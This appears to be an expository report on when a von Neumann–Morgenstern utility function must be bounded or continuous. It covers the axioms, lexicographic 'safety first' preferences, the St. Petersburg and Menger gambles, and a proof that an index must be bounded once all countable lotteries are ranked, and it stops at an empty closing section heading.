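# When must a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function be bounded or continuous? Expected utility on unbounded outcome spaces

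## Lotteries, axioms and the utility index

Expected-utility theory is the standard account in economics and statistics of how to choose between gambles. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and ranks each gamble by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1738, using the logarithm of the money won as the utility. According to Peter Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), nobody before the twentieth century derived the rule from plausible conditions on a person's preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the derivation that economists now learn.

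Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is simplest when each gamble has only finitely many possible outcomes. It needs more care when outcomes have no upper or lower limit, as with money, because utility may then also grow without limit, and some gambles, most famously Bernoulli's St. Petersburg gamble, can have an infinite average. How much of the theory still holds depends on a few conditions and on which gambles a person must be able to rank.

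### Lotteries and preferences

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a *simple lottery* is one with finitely many possible outcomes. For example, $50 for certain is a simple lottery with one outcome, and a ticket with a 30% chance of $100 and a 70% chance of $200 is a simple lottery with two.

*Mixing* combines two lotteries into a third. Let P be the ticket just described, and let Q pay $100 or $300 with equal chances. Fishburn mixes 10% of P with 90% of Q, as though a first draw decided which ticket to play. The mixture pays $100 with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48, $200 with probability 0.07 and $300 with probability 0.45. Its average payoff is $197, which is also 10% of P's average ($170) plus 90% of Q's ($200). The average of a mixture can always be calculated this way, and the whole theory depends on that fact.

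A preference is *complete* if, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is *transitive* if, whenever P is at least as good as Q and Q at least as good as R, P is at least as good as R. Fishburn gives a small example against transitivity. Someone may be indifferent between a coin flip for $100 or nothing and a certain $35, and also between the same flip and a certain $36, but still prefer $36 to $35. In the MIT lecture notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) observes that a transitive person who cannot tell apart sums that differ by less than some tiny amount must be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. The theory still assumes transitivity.

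### Independence and the Archimedean axiom

*Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Suppose a person prefers an 80% chance of $100 to a sure $50. Now mix each option with a ticket worth $80 or $100 with equal probability, so that the person has a 10% chance of getting the option and a 90% chance of getting the ticket. The mixture containing the sure $50 should be worse, since the two mixtures differ only in that 10%. They are hard to compare when written as single lotteries, one giving $50, $80 or $100 with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and the other giving $0, $80 or $100 with probabilities 0.02, 0.45 and 0.53. Fishburn suggests that the axiom can help a person who is unsure here decide.

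Independence is also the axiom people most famously violate. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the test below, which is easy to understand if a hundred numbered tickets decide the prize.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

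Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Yet A and B differ only on the first eleven of the 100 tickets, and C and D differ only on those same tickets, in exactly the same way. Under independence, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. Allais took the pattern as evidence against the axiom. Leonard Savage, whose own version of the theory appeared in 1954, thought that many people would want to revise their choices once they saw the conflict. The dispute concerns prizes of ordinary size and does not involve infinity, so this report assumes independence from here on.

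The *Archimedean axiom* concerns three lotteries in order of preference. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R, with positive weight on both, is better than Q, and another such mixture is worse than Q. For example, a 99% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, might be better than a sure $50, while a 1% chance would surely be worse. The axiom excludes any good or harm so great that even the smallest chance of it outweighs the other outcomes. Someone who would refuse any added risk of death, whatever the sum of money offered, violates it.

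A related axiom, mixture continuity, requires the set of weights at which a mixture of P and R is at least as good as Q to be closed, and likewise the set at which it is at most as good. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) reports that the two axioms are equivalent when a preference is complete, transitive and independent. *Expected Utility Without Assuming Continuity* (Bauch 2026) replaces continuity with the geometric condition that some finite set of indifferent lotteries spans a hyperplane. With three prizes, two indifferent lotteries are enough.

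### The theorem, and how to measure a utility

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference over all simple lotteries is complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean if and only if there is a real-valued function u on outcomes such that the person prefers P to Q exactly when the average of u is higher under P than under Q. The function u, called the *utility index*, is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of a constant.

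The proof shows how to measure utility. In Fishburn's example, the owner of a small construction firm is preparing a bid. We assign utilities 0 and 1 to two reference outcomes, a loss of $10,000 and a profit of $100,000. Independence implies that a larger chance of the better reference outcome is always preferable. A gamble with an 80% chance of the profit and one with a 50% chance differ in only 30% of cases, where the first yields the profit and the second yields the loss.

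A sure profit of $50,000 lies between these two outcomes, and its utility is the chance p of the $100,000 (with the $10,000 loss otherwise) that is exactly as good. The gamble is worse than the sure profit at p = 0 and better at p = 1, so the ranking switches at one point. The Archimedean axiom ensures indifference there. If the gamble were strictly better at that point, mixing in a little more of the loss would leave it still better, so the switch would have come at a lower p. The same reasoning rules out its being strictly worse. Fishburn's owner switches at 0.8 for a profit of $50,000 and at 0.5 for a profit of $10,000, so u($50,000) = 0.8 and u($10,000) = 0.5.

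Any lottery over outcomes between the references reduces to a single number. The three axioms together imply that a person can replace any part of a lottery with something indifferent to it without changing the lottery's ranking. In an even chance of $10,000 and $50,000, replacing each sum with its equivalent gamble leaves a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 chance of the $100,000 profit. This probability is the average of u over the lottery. The owner therefore prefers the lottery to a 60% chance of $100,000, but prefers a 70% chance to the lottery.

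Outcomes outside the range of the two references need a different comparison. Suppose the contract might bring $400,000. No gamble between the references can match that, since even the best of them gives only $100,000. Instead, we find the probability of winning $400,000, with the $10,000 loss otherwise, that makes the gamble exactly as good as a sure $100,000. If that probability is one half, then 1 = 0.5 × u($400,000) + 0.5 × 0, so u($400,000) = 2. In general, if a gamble that gives an outcome with probability p and the lower reference otherwise is exactly as good as the upper reference, that outcome has utility 1/p.

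For an outcome worse than both reference outcomes, the lower reference becomes the sure thing. If the owner is indifferent between losing $10,000 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing $60,000, then 0 = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−$60,000), so u(−$60,000) = −1.5. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, uses the same equations to show that the index is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

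Changing the reference outcomes rescales the utilities but leaves the rankings the same. If −$10,000 is set at 0 and $400,000 at 1, the owner's utility is 0.5 for $100,000 and 0.4 for $50,000, and every utility is half its earlier value. Any two simple lotteries together have finitely many outcomes, including a best and a worst, so there is always a pair of references wide enough to cover them.

The formula 1/p also gives a concrete meaning to an index with no upper limit. If u is unbounded above, then for every probability, however small, some prize is large enough that the owner would give up a sure $100,000 for that chance of winning it, with a $10,000 loss otherwise. If u is bounded above, some probabilities are too small for any prize to justify the gamble. The theorem permits both kinds of index. A person who ranks simple lotteries by their average payoff satisfies every axiom, and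 their index is the payoff itself, which has no limit in either direction.

### The domain, U, u and the average of u

Four things are easy to run together at this point, and most of the trouble with unbounded outcomes comes from doing so.

The *domain* is the set of lotteries that the preference has to rank. Fishburn uses all simple lotteries, partly because any mixture of simple lotteries is also simple, and partly because gambles with one or two outcomes are useful for estimating u, even when no real choice involves them. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, call the assumption that the preference ranks all simple lotteries "sometimes as heroic" as Savage's assumption that every function from states of the world to consequences is an available act. Enlarging the domain also strengthens the axioms, because they then apply to more lotteries.

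The *affine functional* U gives a number to each lottery in the domain. It ranks the lotteries as the person does, and the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of the lotteries mixed. Many other functions give the same ranking. The cube of U is one, but it need not be affine, because the cube of an average is not generally the average of the cubes.

The index u assigns to each outcome x the value that U gives to getting x for certain.

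The average of u under a lottery is the sum of probability times utility, or the integral when outcomes form a continuum. On simple lotteries this average equals U. A lottery P giving x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ is a mixture of n sure things, and U preserves mixtures, so U(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This argument fails for lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, because no finite number of mixings builds such a lottery out of sure things. The axioms still deliver a U, since the existence proof needs only a set of lotteries that is closed under mixing. But they leave the value of U on the new lotteries "in principle free to choose", as Spinu and Wakker (2012) put it in *Expected Utility without Continuity*. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, likewise find that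 independence and the Archimedean axiom yield an affine U, but that a further condition is needed to make U an average of u. When U equals the average of u, and that average is finite, for every lottery in the domain, the preference has an *expected-utility representation*.

Sometimes a weak further condition is enough. Suppose a lottery pays any amount between $0 and $100, all equally likely, and a person's preferences satisfy dominance, meaning that higher payoffs at every level make a lottery at least as good. Rounding every payoff down to a whole dollar gives a simple lottery that is no better than the original, and rounding up gives one that is no worse. The averages of u under the two rounded lotteries differ by one hundredth of u($100) − u($0). Rounding to cents makes the gap a hundred times smaller, and finer steps shrink it towards zero. U of the original lottery always lies between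 the two rounded averages, and so does the original's own average of u, so U must equal that average. The argument needs a highest and a lowest payoff. If payoffs have no upper limit, rounding up in steps still leaves infinitely many of them, and there may be no simple lottery that dominates the original.

### Bounded, continuous, and two kinds of limit

Nothing so far depends on any notion of one outcome being near another, or of a largest or smallest outcome. In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor made this explicit with *mixture sets*. A mixture set is a collection of objects of any kind, with a rule for combining two of them in given proportions. The rule must satisfy a few arithmetical conditions; for example, combining two objects in the proportions 1 and 0 returns the first. Denti explains that Herstein and Milnor wanted to prove the theorem without a topology, the mathematical structure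 that fixes which lotteries count as close to one another.

So the theorem alone does not guarantee that the index is bounded or continuous. An index is *bounded* if all its values lie between two fixed numbers. On sums of money from zero upwards, x/(x + 100) is bounded, since it never reaches 1, whereas the square root of x eventually passes any number. An index is *continuous* if small changes in the outcome make only small changes in utility. Neither property implies the other. The square root is continuous and unbounded. Delbaen and colleagues use an index that is 0 for negative sums, 1 from $0 to $1 and 2 above that, so it is bounded but jumps twice. Changing the index's zero and unit affects neither property, so both depend only on the preference.

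Preferences over lotteries can also be continuous, which requires defining when lotteries approach a limit. Lotteries *converge weakly* to a limit if, for every bounded continuous function of the outcome, the function's average under the lotteries approaches its average under the limit. Consider a lottery that pays $100 with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. As n grows, the average of any such function f, which is f($0) × (1 − 1/n) + f($100)/n, approaches f($0), so the lotteries converge weakly to nothing for certain. A preference is *weakly continuous* if, whenever every lottery in a weakly converging sequence is at least as good as Q, so is the limit, and likewise for "at most as good". The Archimedean axiom requires far less, since it concerns only mixtures of two lotteries.

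A probability is *countably additive* if the chance that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate chances. With a fair coin, the chances that the first head comes on toss one, two, three and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to 1, the chance that a head ever comes. A *finitely additive* probability has to obey this rule only for finite lists. Schmeidler and Wakker give an example in which the rule fails for an endless list. A fraction between 0 and 1 is drawn so that the chance of landing in any interval equals the interval's length. Each fraction then has probability zero. The fractions can be written out in one endless list, so their separate chances sum to zero, although one of them is certain to come up.

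For simple lotteries, the axioms guarantee that u exists but don't restrict its shape. When the outcome space is unbounded and the domain includes lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, four questions need separate answers: when an index exists, when it must be continuous, when it must be bounded, and when U, the value that the axioms supply, equals the expected value of u.

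## Putting safety before any amount of money: what the Archimedean axiom does

The Archimedean axiom lets us represent each outcome by a single number. A person's preferences can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate this axiom, and then there may be no utility function that fits them.

Suppose a cautious person is choosing between lotteries over three outcomes: death, £0 and £1. The person prefers the lottery with the lower probability of death and, if those probabilities are equal, the one with the higher probability of £1. Economists call this preference *lexicographic* because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

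### Which axioms the cautious person satisfies

Let d be a lottery's probability of death and w its probability of paying £1. Its expected money is then w pounds.

The preference is complete because the person can compare any two lotteries by d, or by w if their values of d are equal. It is also transitive. Suppose P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as R. Then d is no higher for P than for Q, and no higher for Q than for R. If d is lower for P than for R, P is better than R. If d is the same for all three, w is at least as high for P as for R, so P is at least as good as R.

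The ranking satisfies independence. Suppose P and Q are each mixed with the same third lottery, which gets a weight of 60%. The third lottery adds the same amount to d in both mixtures, and the same amount to w, so the gaps in d and w between the mixtures are 40% of the gaps between P and Q. Each gap keeps its direction or stays at zero, so the mixtures rank as P and Q do. The same argument works for any other weight below 100%.

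A person who puts safety before any amount of money violates the Archimedean axiom. They prefer £1 to £0 and £0 to death, so the axiom requires some mixture of £1 and death, with positive weight on both, to be better than a sure £0. But every such mixture carries some risk of death, so they rank it below a sure £0, even if the risk is one in a billion.

The other half of the axiom also fails, for different lotteries. The person prefers a sure £0 to an even chance of death or £1, and prefers that gamble to an even chance of death or £0. Mixing any amount of the sure £0 into the worst lottery brings the risk of death below one half, so every such mixture is better than the middle lottery, whereas the axiom requires some mixture to be worse. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* proves that the two halves of the axiom are equivalent for preferences that satisfy additivity, a condition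 similar to independence.

No expected-utility index can represent this preference. Set u(£0) = 0 and u(£1) = 1, and let u(death) = −L for some positive number L. A gamble with a risk q of death, and £1 otherwise, has expected utility (1 − q) − qL, which is above zero whenever q is below 1/(1 + L). If L is a billion, the gamble has a higher expected utility than £0 at a risk of one in two billion, but the person still refuses it. A larger L lowers the threshold 1/(1 + L) but never to zero, so the person still refuses some gambles with positive expected utility.

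Dropping the expected-utility form would not help, because no real-valued function ranks these lotteries correctly. For each d between 0 and 1, the function would have to assign a higher number to "death with probability d, otherwise £1" than to "death with probability d, otherwise £0". Some fraction lies between those two numbers. The gaps for different values of d cannot overlap, since both lotteries with the lower risk of death beat both with the higher risk, so each d needs a different fraction. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of d and only countably many fractions.

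### Two numbers instead of one

Two utilities per outcome are enough to represent the cautious person's ranking. Let the first be 0 for death and 1 for both £0 and £1. Let the second be 1 for £1 and 0 for the other two outcomes. A lottery with probability d of death and probability w of £1 then has average utilities 1 − d and w. Comparing lotteries by the first average, and by the second only if the first averages are equal, reproduces the ranking exactly.

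Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms can always be represented this way. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the result for a finite number n of outcomes. A preference is complete and transitive and satisfies independence if and only if a list of expected utilities, compared in order, represents it, and the list never needs more than n − 1 entries. They sketch a geometric proof. Independence makes the differences P − Q, where P is better than Q, a convex cone that excludes zero, so some plane through zero has the whole cone on or to one side of it. That plane gives the first utility. If some differences lie in the plane itself, a second cut within the plane separates those, and so on. Each cut removes a dimension, so the process ends. For the cautious person, the first utility ranks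 lotteries by risk of death, and the second ranks those with equal risk by money.

The list is less unique than an ordinary utility function, because one can not only change each utility's zero and unit but also add any multiple of an earlier utility to a later one. The second utility of death could therefore be −1 or a million without changing any choice.

Blume and colleagues also describe uses that the economist John Chipman found for such rankings. An investor might first minimise the probability of bankruptcy and then maximise expected wealth. Another might first maximise the chance of reaching some target wealth. Chipman proposed this second rule to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

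With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite unless a further axiom limits it. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of Hausner's result, which obtains the levels by sorting the intervals between better and worse lotteries into classes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, extend the result by dropping completeness as well, and still represent preferences by functions compared lexicographically.

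Another approach keeps one number per outcome but uses the hyperreal numbers, which include all the real numbers and also infinite numbers, larger than every whole number. Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) starts with an ordinary index for ordinary outcomes and gives infinite utility to outcomes that a person would take any chance of getting, however small. The same method works for harms. If I is an infinite number and the utilities of death, £0 and £1 are −I, 0 and 1, then a lottery with probability d of death and w of £1 has value w − dI, and any difference in d outweighs any difference in w.

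An ordinary index can also serve as an approximation. Call P *much better* than Q if P stays better after any sufficiently small change to either lottery. According to the mathematical appendix to *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a complete and transitive preference over lotteries on finitely many outcomes that satisfies independence has an ordinary index, even without the Archimedean axiom, that ranks P above Q exactly when P is much better. The lotteries that tie with any given one on this index form a set of lower dimension, unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries. For the cautious person, the index is the probability of survival, and money only breaks ties. The forum essay *VNM expected utility theory* similarly treats ordinary utility as recording only those preferences that are finitely comparable to the strongest ones involved. On that reading, the cautious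 person's utility depends on survival when death is possible and on money when it is not.

### A sure £1 against a chance of £M

Now consider someone who, unlike the cautious person, cares only about expected money, so that u(x) = x for all x ≥ 0. This person chooses between a sure £1 and a gamble that pays £M with probability p and nothing otherwise. The gamble has expected utility pM, so the person is indifferent at p = 1/M, takes the gamble if p is higher and refuses it if p is lower.

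The threshold approaches zero as M grows but never reaches it. For every prize, the gamble is worse than the sure £1 if the chance of winning is small enough and better if the chance is large enough. The Archimedean axiom requires this, and it holds even though the index is unbounded.

The bounded index x/(x + 100) makes a useful comparison. Its threshold is (M + 100)/(101M).

| Prize £M | Threshold if u(x) = x | Threshold if u(x) = x/(x + 100) |
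|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10% | 10.9% |
| £1,000 | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| £1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.99% |

With the bounded index, the threshold never falls below 1/101, or about 0.99%. The axiom requires each prize to have its own threshold, but it doesn't require such a floor.

The same holds for losses. If u(x) = x for negative sums too, a person is indifferent between no gamble and one that wins £1 or loses £M when the chance of losing is 1/(M + 1). Such a person would accept a risk of about one in a billion of losing £1 billion for the chance to win £1, while the cautious person accepts no risk of death.

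Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, give the general reason. Any real number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 7 is five eighths of 10 plus three eighths of 2. So if real-valued expected utilities represent a preference, the Archimedean axiom holds, however far apart the utilities are. The axiom excludes infinite ratios between differences in utility but allows any finite ratio, so it doesn't require the utility function to be bounded when all lotteries are simple. It has much stronger consequences when a lottery may have infinitely many prizes.

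### Is the axiom a demand of rationality?

Delbaen and colleagues defend the axiom as "merely a one dimensional regularity assumption" about the line of mixtures between two lotteries. But a rational person need not accept a condition just because it is mild. The cautious person prefers a sure £1 to £0, but prefers £0 to any mixture of £1 and death, however small the chance of death. Anyone who thinks the preference should reverse as soon as there is any risk will not be persuaded by how little else the axiom requires.

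A common argument for the axiom is that people routinely accept small risks of death for small gains, as when they cross a busy road to get a bargain or drive without a seat belt. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this shows only that taking such risks can be reasonable, not that refusing them is unreasonable. They take more seriously the case of someone who refuses every time. A person who turns down $1 a million times, each time to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, gives up $1 million to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. They answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not.

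That answer is less convincing for someone who keeps the other axioms. By Hausner's theorem, they must compare at least some lotteries lexicographically, so they follow a fixed ranking and will refuse whenever they face the same choice. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves object that if one lottery is worse on the first level by any amount, no advantage on the second can make up for it. Almost everything people do has some effect on their risk of death, so the cautious person's preference for more money would almost never affect a decision.

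Some people accept this consequence where safety is at stake. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study automated decision-making with an axiom they call Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of a particular critically unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. They keep the Archimedean condition among the safe lotteries and obtain a utility with two levels.

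The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a different argument, which starts from small losses. He imagines a series of annual incomes that falls from over $1 million to zero, one dollar at a time. A small risk of losing one dollar seems acceptable for a large enough chance of gaining one. Yet a rich person might refuse to take any risk of losing everything to gain one more dollar. Temkin argues that these judgements conflict, given transitivity and the principle that equally good prizes can replace each other in a lottery.

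Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find that Temkin's proof is circular because it assumes expected utility, but they supply a better one. Take five outcomes, a to e, from best to worst. Suppose b is as good as an even chance of a or c, c is as good as an even chance of b or d, and d is as good as an even chance of c or e. Replacing d in the second gamble, and then c in the first, makes b as good as a lottery with a 1/8 chance of e. The lottery's best outcome is a, which may be only slightly better than b. A longer series of outcomes makes the chance of the worst one smaller but never zero, because a product of finitely many positive probabilities is positive.

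Anyone who accepts the axiom at every small step, along with these two principles, must therefore accept some risk of disaster for a small gain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz would give up the small steps. As income falls, it changes at some point from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, and a person might refuse any risk of crossing that line. They think the line is vague, which would explain why each step looks harmless. The drawback is that a single dollar somewhere in the series must matter infinitely more than the dollar before it. Karsten Klint Jensen argues in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (2012) that Temkin's puzzle mixes two inconsistent ways of adding up value, and that the result is only a corollary of expected-utility theory. Rejecting independence doesn't remove the conflict either, since Stefánsson derives it in *Continuity and catastrophic risk* (2021) from transitivity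 and a weak principle about trade-offs.

Other critics think that some values are incomparable. Someone may be unable to say whether a longer life or a closer friendship is better, yet not think them equally good. This is mainly an objection to completeness, an axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought "very dubious", but it also bears on the Archimedean axiom. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) proves that, given the remaining assumptions of Herstein and Milnor's theorem, a preference that satisfies both the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity must be complete. Under those assumptions, a person with incomparable values has to violate at least one of the two.

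Observing choices cannot settle the dispute. Three choices can show that someone violates transitivity, and the two choices in Allais's test can show a violation of independence. But suppose a person refuses £1 at a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, then at one in a million, then at one in a billion. If q is the smallest risk refused so far, every refusal maximises expected utility when u(death) = −1/q, u(£0) = 0 and u(£1) = 1. Only refusals at every positive risk would contradict the Archimedean axiom. The axiom therefore fails a test from Herbert Simon's *Fit, Finite, and Universal Axiomatization of Theories*, which requires that if a set of observations refutes a theory, some finite part of that set must refute it too.

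Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, proves that in all interesting cases Archimedean axioms are independent of the other axioms of measurement, and that observation can verify them only in trivial cases. One accepted gamble confirms the Archimedean axiom of expected utility for the three outcomes involved, but the axiom covers every ordered trio of lotteries.

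## The St. Petersburg gamble: why ranking every lottery forces a bounded index

For simple lotteries, the Archimedean axiom does not require the utility index to be bounded. That changes once a person must also rank lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. The oldest example is the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize is 2ᵏ dollars with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds $1 to the average payoff, which is therefore infinite. Someone who ranked lotteries by average payoff would pay any sum, however large, for one play, although the chance of winning more than $100 is only 1 in 64.

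### Bernoulli's logarithm

Nicolas Bernoulli put the problem to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. His cousin Daniel answered it in the 1738 paper that introduced expected utility. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of that paper, reports Nicolas's remark that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. Daniel proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to a person's existing wealth. A ducat then matters half as much to someone twice as rich, and every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so the index is a logarithm.

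If we measure utility in doublings, a prize of 2ᵏ dollars has utility k. The gamble's average utility is then 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2, which is the utility of $4. For a player with no other money, $4 is therefore the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum as good as the gamble. Bernoulli's own version pays half as much at every step (1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on), so it is worth 2 ducats to such a player. He calculated that it is worth about 3 ducats to someone who owns ten, 4 to someone who owns a hundred and 6 to someone who owns a thousand.

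Bernoulli also printed a letter of 1728 in which the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer offered two other solutions. In the first, utility is the square root of the money won, and the game is worth about 2.9 ducats. In the second, a sensible person might value any sum above 2²⁴ ducats (about 16.8 million) no more than 2²⁴ ducats. The first 24 prizes then contribute half a ducat each and the later ones contribute one ducat in total, so the game is worth 13 ducats.

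Cramer's capped index is bounded, while the logarithm and the square root are unbounded. All three give Nicolas Bernoulli's game a modest value, so that game alone is not a reason to choose one over the others.

### Menger's larger prizes

The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger replied to Bernoulli by raising the prizes. Suppose the player's utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, and a first head on toss k pays 2^(2ᵏ) dollars: $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on. The utilities of these prizes are 2, 4, 8, 16, …, the same numbers as the dollar prizes in the original game. Each prize again adds 1 to the average, so the expected utility is infinite. According to Menger (1979), in *The role of uncertainty in economics*, he had essentially completed his essay by 1923 and presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927, but it appeared only in 1934.

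The same method works against any index that is unbounded above. Only the size of the prizes changes.

| Index u(x) | Prize with utility 2ᵏ | Fifth prize | Tenth prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2ᵏ | $32 | $1,024 |
| √x | 4ᵏ | $1,024 | $1,048,576 |
| log₂ x | 2^(2ᵏ) | $4,294,967,296 | about $1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Menger's construction fails against a bounded index such as x/(x + 100), because no schedule of prizes can raise expected utility to 1. A person with this index values the original game at about $6.60 and Menger's version at about $37.

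Menger therefore held that utility must have an upper limit to avoid this problem in every game of this type. In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) argues that mathematical errors invalidate Menger's conclusion about unbounded indices, and about Bernoulli's logarithm in particular. According to Peters, Menger's main error was to overlook a second quantity that grows without limit. The logarithm does fall without limit as wealth approaches zero, which matters to a player who must stake nearly everything to buy the ticket. But a person can also compare lotteries that cost nothing, and the expected utility of Menger's game under a logarithmic index is then infinite.

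Menger also assumed that the person ranks every game by its expected utility. The axioms guarantee this only for simple lotteries, which have finitely many possible outcomes, and this game has infinitely many. A proof that the index must be bounded therefore has to start from the axioms themselves.

### Deriving the upper bound

The proof needs four assumptions beyond a complete and transitive preference.

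- The domain contains all *countable lotteries*, those whose possible outcomes fit into a single list, finite or endless.
- The preference satisfies independence on this domain.
- It also satisfies the Archimedean axiom there.
- It satisfies dominance in the following form. If we replace outcomes of a lottery, even infinitely many of them, with outcomes that are at least as good, and leave the probabilities alone, the new lottery is at least as good as the old one.

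Since the domain includes all simple lotteries, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives an index u. We can set u(z) = 1 for a modest sure prize z and u(y) = 0 for a worse outcome y. If the outcomes are amounts of money, z might be $1 and y $0.

1. Suppose u is unbounded above. Then for every k there is an outcome xₖ whose utility is at least 2ᵏ.
2. Let S be the lottery that gives xₖ with probability 2⁻ᵏ. It is a countable lottery, so it belongs to the domain.
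3. Let Sₙ be the truncation of S after n terms. It gives the first n prizes with the same probabilities as S and gives y in place of all later prizes. Sₙ is a simple lottery, so its value is its average utility. Each of the n prizes contributes at least 1, so this average is at least n.
4. S comes from Sₙ by replacing y with better outcomes, so by dominance S is at least as good as Sₙ, for every n.
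5. In particular, S is at least as good as S₂, which has a value of at least 2 and is therefore better than z. So S is better than z, and z is better than y. The Archimedean axiom now requires some p above zero for which a p chance of S, with y otherwise, is worse than z.
6. Take any such p and choose n larger than 1/p. By independence, a p chance of S is at least as good as a p chance of Sₙ. The latter is a simple lottery with an average utility of at least pn, which is more than 1, so it is better than z. The p chance of S is therefore better than z as well, which contradicts step 5.

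So u must be bounded above.

For a person who ranks simple lotteries by average payoff, S is the St. Petersburg gamble. If this person can have either a 1% chance of playing it or a sure $1, they must take the chance, because the game truncated after 101 tosses has an average payoff of $101, and even a 1% chance of that truncated game is worth $1.01. The same argument works for a one-in-a-million chance if the game is truncated after 1,000,001 tosses.

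For any single prize, however large, this person would refuse a small enough chance of winning it. But they would accept any nonzero chance of playing the St. Petersburg gamble, because the gamble as a whole behaves like an infinite good even though every prize in it is finite.

### Deriving the lower bound

An index that is unbounded below leads to a contradiction by the same argument, but with the other half of the Archimedean axiom. Choose outcomes wₖ with utilities of −2ᵏ or lower, and let D give wₖ with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Truncate D after n terms by replacing the later, worse outcomes with y. The truncated lottery has average utility −n or lower, and by dominance D is no better than the truncated lottery.

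Since y is better than D and z is better than y, the axiom requires some mixture of z and D, with a positive weight p on D, to be better than y. By independence, this mixture is no better than the same mixture with D replaced by the truncated lottery, which has expected utility at most (1 − p) − pn. If n is larger than 1/p, this bound is below zero, the utility of y, so no such mixture can be better than y, which contradicts the axiom.

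D therefore has the same role as death did for the cautious person. Someone whose index is unbounded below would have to refuse z if it came with any positive risk of D, even though no single outcome of D is infinitely bad.

### Where dominance enters

For simple lotteries, independence implies dominance. A simple lottery can be improved one outcome at a time, and independence makes each change an improvement, so after finitely many changes the final lottery is at least as good as the original. S differs from Sₙ in infinitely many outcomes, so no finite series of improvements leads from one to the other. Without dominance, a person could prefer each truncation to the one before and still rank S below $1. A later section describes a preference of this kind that satisfies the other axioms.

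An unbounded index u allows a lottery with an infinite average utility, whereas the axioms give every lottery a finite value U. These contradict each other only if U is the average of u, a step that a common short version of the result leaves out. Menger's argument has the same gap. So does Wakker's (1993) remark, in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, that gambles of infinite expected utility exist as soon as utility is unbounded, and that he knows of no "sensible" complete ordering of them. Without a principle such as dominance to give content to "sensible", the axioms do allow a complete ordering.

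The derivation also works with a much weaker dominance condition, used by Fishburn, that compares a lottery only with a sure outcome. If every outcome of a lottery is better than y, the lottery is at least as good as y for certain, and if every outcome is worse than y, y for certain is at least as good as the lottery. Split S into its first n prizes and its *tail*, the lottery over the remaining prizes, which the player faces with probability 2⁻ⁿ. From some n onwards, every prize in the tail is better than y, so the tail is at least as good as y. By independence, S is then at least as good as the lottery that replaces the tail with y.

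Fishburn's proof also reaches the contradiction by a shorter route. U is linear in mixtures, so U(S) is the sum of the first n contributions, each at least 1, plus 2⁻ⁿ times the value of the tail. U(S) is therefore at least n + 2⁻ⁿu(y) for every large n, which is impossible for a real number. This argument uses the Archimedean axiom only indirectly, because that axiom is what gives every lottery a real-number value.

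### Blackwell and Girshick, and Fishburn

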